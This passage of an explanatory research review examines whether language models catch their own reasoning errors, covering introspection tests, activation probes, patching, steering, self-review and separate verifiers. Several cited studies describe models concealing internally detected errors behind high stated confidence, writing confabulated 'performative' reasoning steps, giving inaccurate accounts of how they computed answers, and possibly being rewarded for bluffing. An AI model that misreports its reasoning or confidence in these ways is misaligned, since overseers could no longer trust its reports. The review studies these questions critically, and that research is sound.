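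Lindsey ran an experiment that comes close to testing whether a model catches its own slips. The model read a sentence and had to say what word came to mind, but Lindsey prefilled its answer with a random word, such as "bread". When Lindsey asked in the next turn whether the model had meant to say that or whether it was an accident, the model usually called it an accident.

Lindsey then added the bread pattern to the activations before the prefilled word. The model often accepted the word as intended, and sometimes made up a reason for thinking of bread. Adding the pattern later, while the model read the question about its intention, did not have a similar effect. This suggests the model compared the word with something it had computed before the word appeared, such as its prediction of what it would say. The effect was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models in the study.

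Such a comparison could help with sampling slips. In the pay problem, if a model gives 1.2 a high probability but writes 1.5, the written number conflicts with the earlier prediction. But the comparison can't expose a mistaken belief, because a model that has misread the overtime rate would both predict and write $11.20. It can also wrongly flag a true statement to which the model gave a low probability.

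Even slips were easier to detect in the experiment than in real reasoning. A random word like "bread" has almost no connection to the sentence, while a number the model samples by chance must have had some probability and often looks plausible. Lindsey also asked about the word directly, in a new turn, whereas a model in the middle of a solution would have to make the comparison unprompted.

Later work suggests that models' ability to recognise text they did not write is partly separate from their tendency to reject its content. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) inserted text that argued against a model's usual preferences, for example for blockbuster games over indie games. Models often returned to their usual preference without reporting that someone else had written the text. An unfamiliar style mainly affected whether a model reported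 that the text was not its own, while a conflict with its preferences mainly affected whether it returned to them. A model could therefore correct an inserted reasoning step without recognising that someone else wrote it, or follow the step despite recognising this.

### Noticing that something is unusual

In another experiment, Lindsey told the model that researchers might inject a "thought" into its activations, then asked whether it noticed one. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and correctly named the concept in about 20% of trials. In 100 trials without an injected thought, the regular Claude models never claimed to notice one. When Lindsey skipped the explanation and asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, just 2 of 50 replies suggested introspection. A model that needs this much prompting seems unlikely to volunteer much about its internal states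 while solving a problem.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, question whether such reports are about the model's internal states. In Lindsey's design, a model could succeed just by detecting that something was odd, without identifying whether the oddity came from its activations or from the text. They added trials that left the activations unchanged and used the prompt to push the model towards a concept. Four open-weight models often reported an injection in these trials too, even when explicitly instructed to distinguish the two situations.

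A general sense that something is odd might still help a model catch mistakes, since it could go back and check without knowing what caused that sense. But this could also lead it to question correct steps that are unusual and miss errors that look ordinary.

Models may also detect more than they report. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traced how Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model, answers when researchers ask whether it detects an injected thought. Some internal features push it towards "No" by default, and others suppress those features when the activations are unusual. When the researchers removed a direction in the activations associated with refusing requests, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms rose from zero to 7.3%.

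The unmodified model's "No" was therefore a poor guide to what it could detect. High confidence ratings could hide errors in a similar way if training has made confident statements the default. But nobody has shown that this explains the high ratings in Theron's study, and a planted concept is very different from a wrong multiplication.

Shiller (2026), in *LLM Introspection*, repeated several of these experiments on a wide range of models and described the overall results as "fairly messy". Shiller found that other explanations could account for much of what looks like introspection, which generally weakens the case for it. The strongest evidence comes from closed models such as Claude Opus 4.1. Outsiders can't alter these models' activations, so researchers at the companies would have to show that their models are different.

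### A model's account of how it checks itself

A model may write that it checks each step and revises anything that looks wrong. It could write this even if it does no checking, because its training text contains many descriptions of careful reasoning. One of Lindsey's criteria for introspection is that a report must depend on the state it describes, so that changing the state would change the report. By this criterion, "I check each step" would be evidence of checking only if the model stopped writing it when researchers disabled the check.

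Models' explanations of their own calculations can simply be inaccurate. Scientific American reports that when researchers asked Claude how it had solved an equation, it gave a textbook explanation that didn't match the method it had used. Lindsey pointed out in the same article that people may not know how they do arithmetic in their heads either.

This may be partly because models can report on only a small part of their processing. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a small collection of internal patterns, each linked to a word, that Claude can report on when asked. Claude is less able to report on the rest of its processing. If it compares 1.5 with 1.2 outside these patterns, it may correct the number without being able to explain what prompted the correction.

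Written checking is also uncertain evidence. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) examined 1,704 steps from 314 traces that it had classed as confabulated, meaning they appeared to be made up rather than part of the real reasoning. Measurements of the answer's probability showed that the model's preferred answer didn't change during any of these steps. That makes it doubtful that the steps did much checking but doesn't rule it out, since a genuine check of a right answer would also leave the answer unchanged. To tell the two apart, researchers would need to make the answer wrong and see whether the same kind of step then changes it.

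## Signs of error inside the model

A model can rate a wrong step as 99% likely to be correct even when it has computed something that conflicts with that step. Because its ratings can't show whether such a conflict exists, researchers look at its activations instead.

### What probing, patching and steering can prove

To train a probe, researchers record activations from many solutions, label each solution or step as right or wrong, and fit a simple formula that predicts the label. If the probe works on new problems, the activations contain information that correlates with correctness, but that information may have nothing to do with an error. Activations also reflect how hard a problem is, so a probe that recognises hard problems will correctly flag many wrong answers without detecting any wrong step. A flexible probe may also do some of the calculation itself, for example by reading 327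 and 471 from the activations and adding them.

Even a perfect probe shows only that researchers can read the information, not that the model uses it. Researchers test whether the model uses it by patching and steering. In patching, they copy activations from one run into another and see whether the output changes. In steering, as in Tsui's experiment, they push activations along a direction while the model writes. If the output changes, those activations can influence it, though the model might never make such a change on its own. A patch that leaves the output unchanged is weaker evidence, because the copied activations may not fit the text around them.

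### Comparing two numbers without redoing the sum

In *The Validation Gap*, Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) used patching to find out how small models check a sum. They gave four models short word problems with finished solutions and asked whether the reasoning was valid. For example, if Jane has 5 apples and gets 8 more, the correct solution has the equation 5 + 8 = 13 and a closing sentence saying she has 13 apples. The flawed versions put a wrong number, such as 16, in the equation, the closing sentence or both.

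The table shows how often each model rejected the flawed version and also accepted the correct one:

| Model | Error in the equation only | Error in the closing sentence only | Same error in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60.5% | 59.0% | 12.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 99.0% | 98.5% | 3.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 87.7% | 86.4% | 12.3% |
| Phi-3-Mini (3.8B) | 89.5% | 89.4% | 41.0% |

All four models gave the right result every time they had to complete the equation themselves, but they still accepted 5 + 8 = 16 if the 16 appeared twice.

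The explanation lies in certain attention heads, the parts of a layer that determine how much each token draws on earlier ones. In the lower and middle layers, Bertolazzi and colleagues found "consistency heads", which respond strongly when the digits in the closing sentence match those in the equation. An incorrect solution with 16 in both places produces the same matching pattern as a correct one.

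To test whether these heads affect the model's verdict, the researchers ran Qwen2.5-1.5B on solutions with the repeated error but replaced the attention patterns of six consistency heads. The new patterns came from solutions in which only the equation was wrong, so the numbers didn't match. Six randomly chosen heads served as the control. Patching the consistency heads made the model much better at rejecting the repeated error, and patching a few such heads had a similar effect in the other three models. The heads therefore help determine the verdict. But the patch supplied a mismatch signal from a different text, at more than three times its normal strength, so the experiment doesn't show that the model could have found the repeated error by itself.

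The model seems to compute the sum elsewhere. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, which has 28 layers, the six patched heads are in layers 12 and 13, but a probe could read the correct sum only in higher layers. Information moves upward through the layers during a forward pass, so a sum available only near the top comes too late for a comparison in the middle. Later tokens don't solve this, because their middle layers can't use the upper layers of earlier tokens. If the model writes the sum out again, however, the number re-enters at the first layer as text.

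To test this account, Bertolazzi and colleagues took Qwen2.5-1.5B's activations from layer 22 at the first digit of the equation's result and added them to layer 1 at the second digit. Accuracy on repeated errors improved by around 81%, and accuracy on errors in the equation alone did not fall much. The same kind of change helped Qwen2.5-Math and Phi-3-Mini considerably, but Llama only modestly.

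Some models separate computing from checking less cleanly than others. A probe could partly read the sum from the middle layers of Phi-3-Mini and Qwen2.5-Math. Phi-3-Mini was also the best at catching repeated errors, as the account would predict, but Qwen2.5-Math was the worst.

These models judged finished solutions in a prompt, and the sums used only single-digit numbers. Still, a model that checked its own written reasoning this way would catch a copying error but miss a miscalculation that the next line repeats.

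### Correct sums behind wrong answers

A model may also hold partial information about the right answer when it is about to write a wrong one. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) studied Gemma 2 2B on three-digit additions such as 327 + 471. They trained two probes on its activations at the equals sign, just before the answer: one to predict the first digit the model would write, and the other to predict the correct first digit.

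Both probes were over 90% accurate in the later layers. The model got half of the test sums wrong, so the second probe must have found the correct digit in at least about 80% of that half. A detector that predicted whether the model's digit would be right was also over 90% accurate.

Sun and colleagues checked whether the probe was doing the addition itself. At layer 5, probes could already read the digits of both numbers with 88% to 100% accuracy, but no probe could recover the sum until much deeper in the network. If the probe were adding the numbers, it should have succeeded as soon as they were readable. Even so, the researchers think it more likely that the probe sharpens partial, noisy information that the model fails to use fully than that the model contains a clean copy of the right answer.

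Probes trained on bare sums also detected errors in written reasoning, with over 80% accuracy on addition-only word problems. When software sent the steps they flagged back to the model with a prompt to try again, the model corrected at most 11% of the wrong steps and made none of the right ones wrong.

### Predicting right and wrong answers

Longer reasoning makes it harder to tell what a probe is detecting. *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) divided the traces of six open-weight reasoning models into sections that each contained an answer, and trained probes to predict whether that answer was right. For R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the probe's AUROC was 0.82 on GSM8K and 0.84 on MATH, a set of competition problems. The probe could partly predict correctness before the model had written the answer.

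The model didn't seem to make full use of this information. When software stopped it at the first answer the probe rated at least 85% likely to be right, it wrote about 24% fewer tokens and its accuracy barely changed, from 88.6% to 88.2%. This is evidence that the model does unnecessary checking after right answers, but it doesn't show whether a low score makes the model recheck a wrong answer.

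The probes transferred well between GSM8K and MATH but poorly to logic problems, where the one trained on GSM8K scored 0.56, close to chance. If the probes had detected a general signal of error, they should have transferred better.

In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) make the stronger claim that models internally detect their errors and conceal them. They trained probes on activations at the end of a trace to tell wrong traces from right ones, and report an AUROC of 0.95 for Qwen2.5-3B. The model's stated confidence averaged 4.55 out of 5 on wrong traces and 4.87 on right ones.

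The evidence supports a weaker claim. The 0.95 comes from the best model, and four others scored between 0.72 and 0.85 on new problems. A probe that read only the first step still scored 0.79, although the traces may not have contained an error by then. At that point, the probe is predicting failure, and the difficulty of the problem could explain much of its success.

Yuan and colleagues compared right and wrong traces on the same problem, which removes differences in difficulty. Wrong traces had clearly higher error scores in three models, but the gap was small in Qwen2.5-14B. In R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the only reasoning model they tested, wrong traces had lower scores, though the difference could have been due to chance. So at least in some models, the signal partly reflects the particular attempt, but less than the headline figure suggests.

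The text classifier used for comparison was also weak. It was based on word frequencies in the first step and scored only 0.59. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) used a stronger text classifier with eleven features of the whole trace, including how often it expressed checking and backtracking and where the answer appeared. On hard mathematics problems, the paper's probe scored 0.81 for both Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B in reasoning mode, against 0.78 and 0.77 for the text features, so most of what the probe could predict was also predictable from the text.

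### Finding the step where a solution is lost

Subhnil and colleagues also asked whether a probe could find the step that ruined a solution. From many points in each wrong trace, they let the model continue 8 or 16 times and counted how often it reached the right answer. Some problems were too hard for the model from the start, and in some traces it could still have succeeded from every point. The traces that came closest to having a single fatal mistake were those where the success rate fell to 10% or less at one step and never recovered.

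At the end of the trace, the probe still gave the answer at least a 50% chance of being right in 81% of Qwen3-8B's traces with a fatal step, compared with 47% of traces where success remained possible throughout. The 50% cutoff is lenient because most traces in the full data set were correct, but the probe missed far more of the cases where a warning would have been most useful.

No single probe located the fatal step better than a rule that guessed a late step from the length of the trace alone. For the 4B model, a probe trained for this task did worse than the rule in all ten runs. For the 8B model, the probe's score was lower at the fatal step than at other steps in similar positions, but this signal was too weak to identify the step. These results contrast sharply with the near-perfect detection of inserted errors in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, and they are a serious problem for anyone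 who wants to use a probe to monitor a model's reasoning as it writes.

### Trying to put the signal to use

If a model's activations show that an attempt is failing, changing them might correct it. Yuan and colleagues tried several ways of using such signals to improve the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B and 7B. Steering away from the direction that the probe associated with errors raised accuracy by at most four percentage points. Using the probe to choose the best of 12 attempts gave 62% for the 3B model and 70% for the 7B model, while a majority vote gave 75% for both. At least one of the 12 attempts was right about 90% of the time, so the probe was poor at telling good attempts from bad ones on the same problem, as would be expected if it mostly measured the problem's difficulty.

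Yuan and colleagues also blended in activations from a correct solution to the same problem. With an equal blend, the 3B model's accuracy fell from 65% to zero because its output became incoherent. A patch that makes the output incoherent would fail whether or not the error signal causes mistakes, yet they take this result as their strongest evidence that the signal is "diagnostic, not causal". Subtracting the error direction, another of their interventions, raised the 7B model's accuracy from 33% to 47%, although the percentages suggest a sample of only about 15 problems.

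Jia and Mu got a cleaner negative result when they steered a model along a direction that their probe linked to errors carrying through to the answer. They used 66 continuations that bypassed the altered step, 66 that corrected it and 66 that followed it. The direction had no more effect than a random one at any strength, so they concluded that the probe detects a signal but can't be used to control it. An early summary seemed to show a large effect only because it pooled the groups, whose error rates were very different but barely changed with steering.

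Patching can sometimes recover a right answer from a failed attempt. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) describes a form of patching that copies activations from single tokens of a written solution into a run where the model answers the same question directly. With Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on GSM8K, this often produced the right answer, even when the written solution had ended in a wrong one. The activations at some tokens therefore held useful information, but to use it, the model would need a way to identify those tokens.

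### Wrong reasoning followed by a right answer

Reasoning models can give the right answer in their reply even after their reasoning has arrived at a wrong one. Phan, Nguyen and colleagues studied this in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*. They had GPT-5 write the start of a reasoning trace and stop right after an arithmetic error. The model being tested continued the reasoning, then wrote its reply to the user.

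In one problem, ducks lay 16 eggs a day, their owner eats 3 and bakes with 4, and she sells the rest at $2 each. The inserted opening contained the error 3 + 4 = 6. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B continued from this error and calculated that 10 eggs were left and that she makes $20. Its reply then gave 3 + 4 = 7, 9 eggs left and $18, without mentioning the earlier figures.

This happened in 55% to 78% of GSM8K cases for three R1-Distill models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters. They corrected the error within their reasoning in fewer than 6%. Qwen3-4B did so more often, in 42.7% of GSM8K cases and 81.9% of MATH-500 cases. In another 20.1% of GSM8K cases, it corrected the error only in the reply.

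Phan and colleagues conclude that models detect the error internally and correct it without saying so. They also report that this almost disappears when the errors are the models' own, with a recovery rate of 1.9% for the 8B model on GSM8K and less than 1% in every other case. However, those percentages divide by all traces. Dividing by the traces with wrong reasoning gives these rates:

| Model | GSM8K traces with wrong reasoning | Right answer after wrong reasoning |
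|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 4.1% | 5% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 17.5% | 11% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 7.3% | 7% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 5.5% | 9% |

On MATH-500, the four models together had only about three such recoveries. Silent recovery from natural errors is therefore uncommon but not negligible, and its rate is far lower than for inserted errors.

### Detecting the error or solving the problem again

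A simpler explanation is that the model solves the problem again from scratch when it writes its reply, without detecting any error. It would then usually succeed after an inserted error but repeat an error of its own.

Phan and colleagues ran several controls to address this. The table shows how often the model gave a right answer on GSM8K without first correcting its reasoning:

| Condition | Qwen3-4B | R1-Distill 8B | R1-Distill 14B | R1-Distill 32B |
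|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning continues after the error | 20.1% | 55.1% | 77.4% | 74.0% |
| Reasoning ends right after the error | 80.5% | 67.3% | 77.6% | 80.1% |
| Question hidden | 12.1% | 41.4% | 62.0% | 66.8% |
| Reply must start "Based on my thinking above," | 12.2% | 31.6% | 55.3% | 62.6% |

A model can redo a calculation with the question hidden because the faulty reasoning still contains the numbers. If it reads that the owner eats 3 eggs and bakes with 4, it can add them again without seeing the question. This weakens the paper's argument that models can't be ignoring the faulty reasoning and starting over, since they recover even with the question hidden.

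The results in the second row are particularly consistent with the models solving the question afresh. When the reasoning ended right after the error, the models had the question and one bad line to work from, and their replies were right 67% to 81% of the time. Every model recovered less often when told to base its reply on its reasoning, as one would expect if it had otherwise been working partly from the question.

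In one control, GPT-5 rewrote the problems with new numbers, names and settings. The models still recovered in 49% to 72% of cases, so they weren't just remembering published answers. They may be detecting their errors, but none of these experiments separates detection from solving the problem a second time.

### A direction that makes models more critical

Phan and colleagues also looked for a pattern in the activations that goes with recovery. They averaged the activations over the reply in runs that had recovered from an inserted error, did the same for ordinary correct runs, and called the difference between the two averages the critique vector. The words this vector makes more likely include "Wait" and "however" for the 32B model and "wrongly" and "Nope" for Qwen3-4B.

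A probe separated the two kinds of run almost perfectly, but only one kind has faulty reasoning in its context, so the probe could have been detecting that instead of recovery. To rule this out, the researchers applied the probe to runs that had the same inserted errors but ended in wrong answers. It classed 64% to 68% of them as recovered, which the researchers describe as close to a coin toss. But a probe that detected only recovery would have classed almost none of them as recovered, so this one must partly detect the faulty reasoning.

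A new probe, trained only on runs with inserted errors, distinguished recovered runs from unrecovered ones with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.99 on GSM8K. Its input came from the reply, which in recovered runs already contained the corrected calculation, so it could have detected the result of the recovery rather than its cause.

Steering gives better evidence that the direction matters. Phan and colleagues found that adding it made all four models more accurate at finding errors in other people's solutions, and subtracting it made them less accurate. Adding it raised accuracy by 1.8 to 2.5 percentage points on ProcessBench and by 1.3 to 7.3 on BIG-Bench Mistake, a set of faulty reasoning on varied logic tasks. Steering with the model's representation of the word "wrong" had no consistent effect. The direction also affected recovery from inserted errors. Qwen3-4B's accuracy on GSM8K with such errors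 rose from 77% to nearly 90% when the direction was added and fell to just over 50% when it was subtracted.

The effect on ordinary problems was small or hard to interpret. On MATH-500, changes ranged from a loss of 0.2 points to a gain of 1.4. On GSM8K, Qwen3-4B rose from 57.7% to 62.9%, but the same paper elsewhere gives the model's normal accuracy on that set as about 96%.

These results don't contradict the failure of Jia and Mu's steering, because their direction predicted whether an error would reach the answer, while the critique vector pushes the model towards words of doubt. Like Tsui's conversational-role direction, the critique vector can bring out corrections that the model had the knowledge to make. The experiments don't show that the model activates this vector in response to its own mistakes.

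### Mistakes that a model registers as it makes them

The most direct evidence that a model's internal state reflects a mistake it has just made comes from Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*. They trained models from scratch on computer-generated word problems in which many quantities depend on one another. Each sentence of a solution names one quantity and then computes it. The usual mistake is to name a quantity before computing everything it depends on. The model can't delete the name, so the sentence is already wrong at that point.

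A probe applied just after the name read whether the model's activations marked that quantity as ready to compute. The probe was 99% accurate over all quantities, but at the model's first mistakes it detected that the quantity wasn't ready only about 60% of the time. The 99% comes mostly from cases the model handles well, and the model's mistakes tend to occur where its internal information is wrong. An earlier paper in the series, also called *Physics of Language Models* (2024), found that many mistakes came from such wrong internal judgements, which this report calls mistaken beliefs, rather than from chance in sampling.

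In the other 60%, the model named a quantity, and its activations then indicated that the quantity was not ready. Ye and colleagues suggest that the model has to evaluate many quantities at once before it writes the name, but can evaluate just one afterwards. This later signal resembles the evidence people gain after making a choice, and it appears within a few tokens of the mistake.

The models had seen only correct solutions in training, and they kept going even when their internal states showed signs of a mistake. Ye and colleagues first tried to use these signs with software outside the model. Whenever the probe detected a mistake, the software returned to the end of the previous sentence and let the model try again. On one set of hard problems, accuracy rose only from 78% to 80%. A perfect detector would have raised it much more.

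Training made a far bigger difference. Ye and colleagues added false starts to the training solutions, each followed by a marker meaning "go back" and then a correct step. With false starts at up to half of the steps, accuracy on the same problems rose from 78% to about 95%, even though the models trained on the same amount of text and so saw fewer problems. This did not teach the models to make mistakes constantly, since those trained with false starts at a fifth of the steps went back less than 0.3 times per problem on average.

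Models that had first learned only from correct solutions didn't improve significantly when the researchers later trained them on corrections using LoRA, a method that adjusts only a small number of added weights. Retraining all the weights worked, but took as much compute as the original training. Detecting these mistakes, by contrast, took almost no extra training.

Tsui, by contrast, greatly reduced Llama 3.1 8B's blind spot with only 5,306 traces. One possible reason is that Llama's original training text included people correcting themselves, whereas the original training text for Ye and colleagues' models contained no corrections. Ye and colleagues' problems also involve only one main kind of mistake, which the model can fix by choosing a different quantity.

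## Separate checkers compared with a model that checks itself

A model that has learned to correct itself still has to find its mistakes with the same network that made them, and with those mistakes still in its context. A separate checker can remove one or both of these handicaps, but it has other drawbacks and misses some errors itself.

Four kinds are common: a second pass by the same model, a process reward model (which its developers train to score each step of a solution, not only the final answer), a probe, and a program such as a calculator or a proof checker. The table compares them with a model checking itself in a single pass:

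| Checker | What it sees | Errors it shares with the writing model | When it acts | Can it stop or rewind the writing? | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself, in a single pass | The question, its text and its activations | Nearly all mistaken beliefs | At any token | It can stop but can't delete | More tokens |
| Second pass | The question and the finished text | Most mistaken beliefs, fewer slips | After the answer | It can start again | One or more further generations |
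| Process reward model | The question and the steps so far | Depends on its training | After each step | Yes, through other software | One evaluation per step |
| Probe | Activations | Most mistaken beliefs | At any token | Yes, through other software | Very little after training |
| Program or proof checker | Formal statements and steps | Few in the steps, all in the problem statement | After a step or a whole proof | Yes, through other software | Writing the reasoning in a formal language |

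### The same model, looking again

Suppose the model that misread the overtime rate is asked to check its solution. The check takes place in a new context, and a developer can leave out the original reasoning so that nothing there supports the $11.20. But the weights are the same, so the model will probably misread "1.2 times the rate" again. The second-order model of monitoring predicts poor error detection when the checker shares the beliefs that led to the error, even if its context is separate.

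A made-up example shows why repeating the check soon stops helping. Suppose that 60 of 100 wrong solutions contain slips and 40 rest on mistaken beliefs. Each pass catches 90% of the remaining slips and the same four mistaken beliefs. The first pass then catches 58 errors and misses 42. A second pass catches most of the remaining slips but no additional mistaken beliefs, so about 37 errors remain. Two checkers that each caught 58% of errors independently would leave about 18.

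Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, tested second passes on models of that time. Each model answered a question, reviewed its answer, and then answered again with the review in its context. These are the accuracies on GSM8K and on CommonSenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge:

| Model | GSM8K: first answer | After one review | After two | CommonSenseQA: first answer | After one review | After two |
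|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4 | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 91.5% | 88.0% | 90.0% | 84.0% | 81.5% | 83.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 62.0% | 43.5% | 36.5% | 64.0% | 37.5% | 36.5% |

Every model did worse after reviewing its answers. Some of the losses represent only a few answers. All the models except GPT-3.5 answered only 200 questions per set, so GPT-4's drop from 95.5% to 91.5% amounts to eight answers. The wording of the request also mattered. When the researchers asked GPT-4 Turbo to verify its answer and explain the verdict, its GSM8K accuracy fell by only half a point.

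Earlier papers had reported gains from the same procedure because their software checked each answer against the answer key and stopped the reviews once the answer was right. With that help, GPT-3.5's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 75.9% to 84.3%. Stopping the reviews kept the model from changing right answers to wrong ones, which it couldn't avoid by itself.

The reviews also used a lot of computation, taking three calls to the model for one round and five for two. Huang and colleagues also compared a debate, in which three copies of GPT-3.5 criticised one another's answers, with a majority vote. When each method used nine responses, the debate scored 83.0% on GSM8K and the vote scored 88.2%.

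Later results for second passes are more favorable. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) found that self-correction methods can raise accuracy, especially on complex reasoning, though some of the methods it compared used outside feedback or extra training. Reasoning models took much longer with these methods and gained little, perhaps because they already do some of this checking as they write.

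More rounds of self-revision can also make a model worse at judging its own work. Communications of the ACM's *Self-Correction in Large Language Models* reports on a study of six models that reviewed and revised their own output in translation, text generation and mathematics. All six favoured their own output, and the bias grew with each round. Revision often improved the wording but not the content. Larger models were less biased.

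### Finding an error and repairing it

A failed review could mean that the model didn't find the error or that it couldn't fix it. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, tested the two abilities separately. They built a test called BIG-Bench Mistake from 2,186 reasoning traces that Google's PaLM 2 produced on five tasks, and labelled the first wrong step in each, mostly by hand. GPT-4 was the best of five models at locating the errors, but it was right on only 52.9% of traces, even with the best of three prompting methods.

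In a test of repair, PaLM 2 was given each trace up to just before the labelled error, then wrote a different step and continued. Depending on the task, this corrected 18% to 44% of wrong answers. Cutting at a random step corrected only 5% to 22%, so knowing the error's location helped considerably.

The paper's title overstates how well the repairs worked, because most of the wrong answers stayed wrong. The software also deleted the faulty step before PaLM 2 continued, so the model never had to reject it. The experiment shows what PaLM 2 could do when returned to an earlier point in its reasoning, which can't happen when a model writes its answer in a single pass.

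Rewinding also made up to 11% of the originally right answers wrong, so its value, as with the break-even rule for warnings, depends on how often the original answers are wrong. Tyen and colleagues calculate that on one of the tasks, rewinding would raise PaLM 2's accuracy to 68.6% if it started at 50%, but lower it to 92.8% if it started at 99%.

Newer models locate errors much better. Von Recum and colleagues ran BIG-Bench Mistake on a range of reasoning models, including OpenAI's o3 from 2025. These are the shares of traces on which a model gave the right location, or correctly said that there was no error:

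| Task | GPT-4 | Qwen3-30B Instruct | Qwen3-30B Thinking | QwQ-32B | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multistep arithmetic | 44.0% | 76.0% | 76.4% | 90.3% | 91.0% |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 62.3% | 82.9% | 83.8% | 94.6% | 92.0% |
| Logical deduction | 40.7% | 57.2% | 76.8% | 66.9% | 82.7% |
| Matching brackets | 17.1% | 15.2% | 38.1% | 66.7% | 88.7% |
| Word sorting | 35.0% | 2.8% | 50.8% | 53.2% | 64.3% |

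Part of the gap comes from how much the models were allowed to write. GPT-4's figures come from a test in which it had to name the wrong step without writing any reasoning first. When Tyen and colleagues had it reason about each step in turn, it scored 90.7% on tracking shuffled objects, close to o3's score. The change did not help with arithmetic, where it scored 41.0%.

Word sorting remained hard even for o3. Unclear labels probably aren't the cause, because the human annotators agreed almost perfectly on this task. Omissions may partly explain the difficulty. In one trace, the wrong step puts three words in the right order but leaves out a fourth, "hypochlorite". Nothing in that line is visibly false, so a checker has to compare it with the original list to find the error.

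Because PaLM 2 wrote all the traces, these scores measure how well newer models check another model's finished work. They don't measure how often o3 would notice the same error in its own reasoning. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) reports that models struggled to locate errors in mathematics solutions even when they could see a correct solution.

### Scoring each step

A process reward model can catch an error before later steps build on it. After each step, software sends it the question and the solution so far. If the step's score is too low, the software discards the step and prompts the writing model for another. In the mug problem, the software could discard "Three boxes of 12 hold 38 mugs" before the next line used the 38.

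A separate checker's independence depends on how developers build it. If they start from the same base model as the one that writes the reasoning, the two models may share many errors. Labels from people or from exact calculations can correct some of these errors, but only the kinds that the labels cover.

A small checker can sometimes locate errors better than a much larger model. Tyen and colleagues trained a small version of PaLM 2 to locate errors on four of their five tasks and tested it on the fifth, varying which task they held out. It found the right location in 33.6% of bracket-matching traces, compared with 11.0% for the larger model that wrote them, but in only 6.0% of logical deduction traces. Its best result on any task was 37.7%, and they estimated that rewinding needs about 60% to 70% accuracy to work well.

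Checking every step also creates more chances for false alarms. The models in the original tests became less accurate on error-free traces when the researchers asked for a verdict on each step instead of one on the whole trace, and less accurate still when they reasoned about each step before judging it.

A probe takes less compute because it reads activations the writing model has already produced. It can also flag a mistake within a token or two. But a probe can use only what the writing model has computed, so if the model has misread the overtime rate, its activations may contain nothing that conflicts with $11.20. Subhnil and colleagues' probes failed to locate fatal steps, and Ye and colleagues gained little by using a probe to trigger rewinds. For now, probes look more useful as a first filter than as the only check.

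### Software that rewinds the context

Beresnev, Makharev and colleagues (2026), in *Search, Fail, Recover*, divide the work differently. Their model decides when to go back, and software does the deleting. It works like this:

1. The model writes one action, which can be a next step, a final answer or a command to return to an earlier step.
2. If it asks to return, the software checks that the earlier step exists and deletes everything after it.
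3. The software adds a short note on why the abandoned branch failed.
4. The model continues from the shortened text.

After a failed branch is deleted, a model without the note has no record of it and can take it again. Adding the notes clearly improved results in tests on small Sudoku puzzles.

To teach the model when to go back, Beresnev and colleagues first trained it on correct solutions. They then let it explore and used an exact checker to mark the branches that failed. Each failed branch became a training example that showed where to go back to.

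Their clearest test resembles a maze. The model sees only the exits from its current position, so a legal move may lead to a dead end several moves later. Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, solved 3.8% of these problems after training on correct routes alone and 76.5% after the full training. It backtracked about twice per problem, and in 47.7% of those cases it returned to exactly the last good position.

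The model can tell from the maze that it has hit a dead end, so it doesn't have to check its reasoning to discover the failure. It mainly has to decide which earlier move to undo. The result is therefore good evidence that small models can learn to locate a failure, but weak evidence that they can detect a subtle one.

The gains elsewhere were smaller. On 4×4 Sudoku, Qwen3-4B solved 82% of a mixed set, compared with 65% after training on correct solutions alone. On Blocksworld, a planning task about stacking blocks, the figures were 50% and 29%, although the paper's abstract gives a gain of only 13 points. Returning to an earlier step explains little of the Blocksworld result, because it helped in only about 11% of the nearly 700 tasks that the fully trained model solved and the other did not. Most of the improvement must have come from choosing better steps the first time.

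More training on failed branches made the returns more accurate but usually lowered the share of Sudoku puzzles the model solved. All the tasks also had exact checkers for training, which ordinary questions rarely have.

### A generator and a verifier

Research mathematics is a harder test because a proof can run for pages and most of its steps are in ordinary language. Google DeepMind's system for it, Aletheia, has a generator, a verifier and a reviser, all of which call the same underlying Gemini model. The generator writes a candidate solution and the verifier checks it for flaws. *Accelerating Mathematical and Scientific Discovery with Gemini Deep Think* (Luong and Mirrokni, 2026) describes three possible outcomes. If the verifier accepts the solution, the system outputs it. If the solution has minor problems, it goes to the reviser, and if it has a critical flaw, the system returns to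 the generator. The system gives up after a set number of attempts.

In *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) found that the model could recognise flaws it had missed while writing once they separated the final output from its reasoning and prompted the model suitably. The design rests on this observation. They suggest that training may reward guessing or bluffing, or that a long reasoning trace may lend misleading support to a wrong solution. The second explanation fits the rebus experiments, in which removing the earlier reasoning made models much more likely to abandon a wrong answer.

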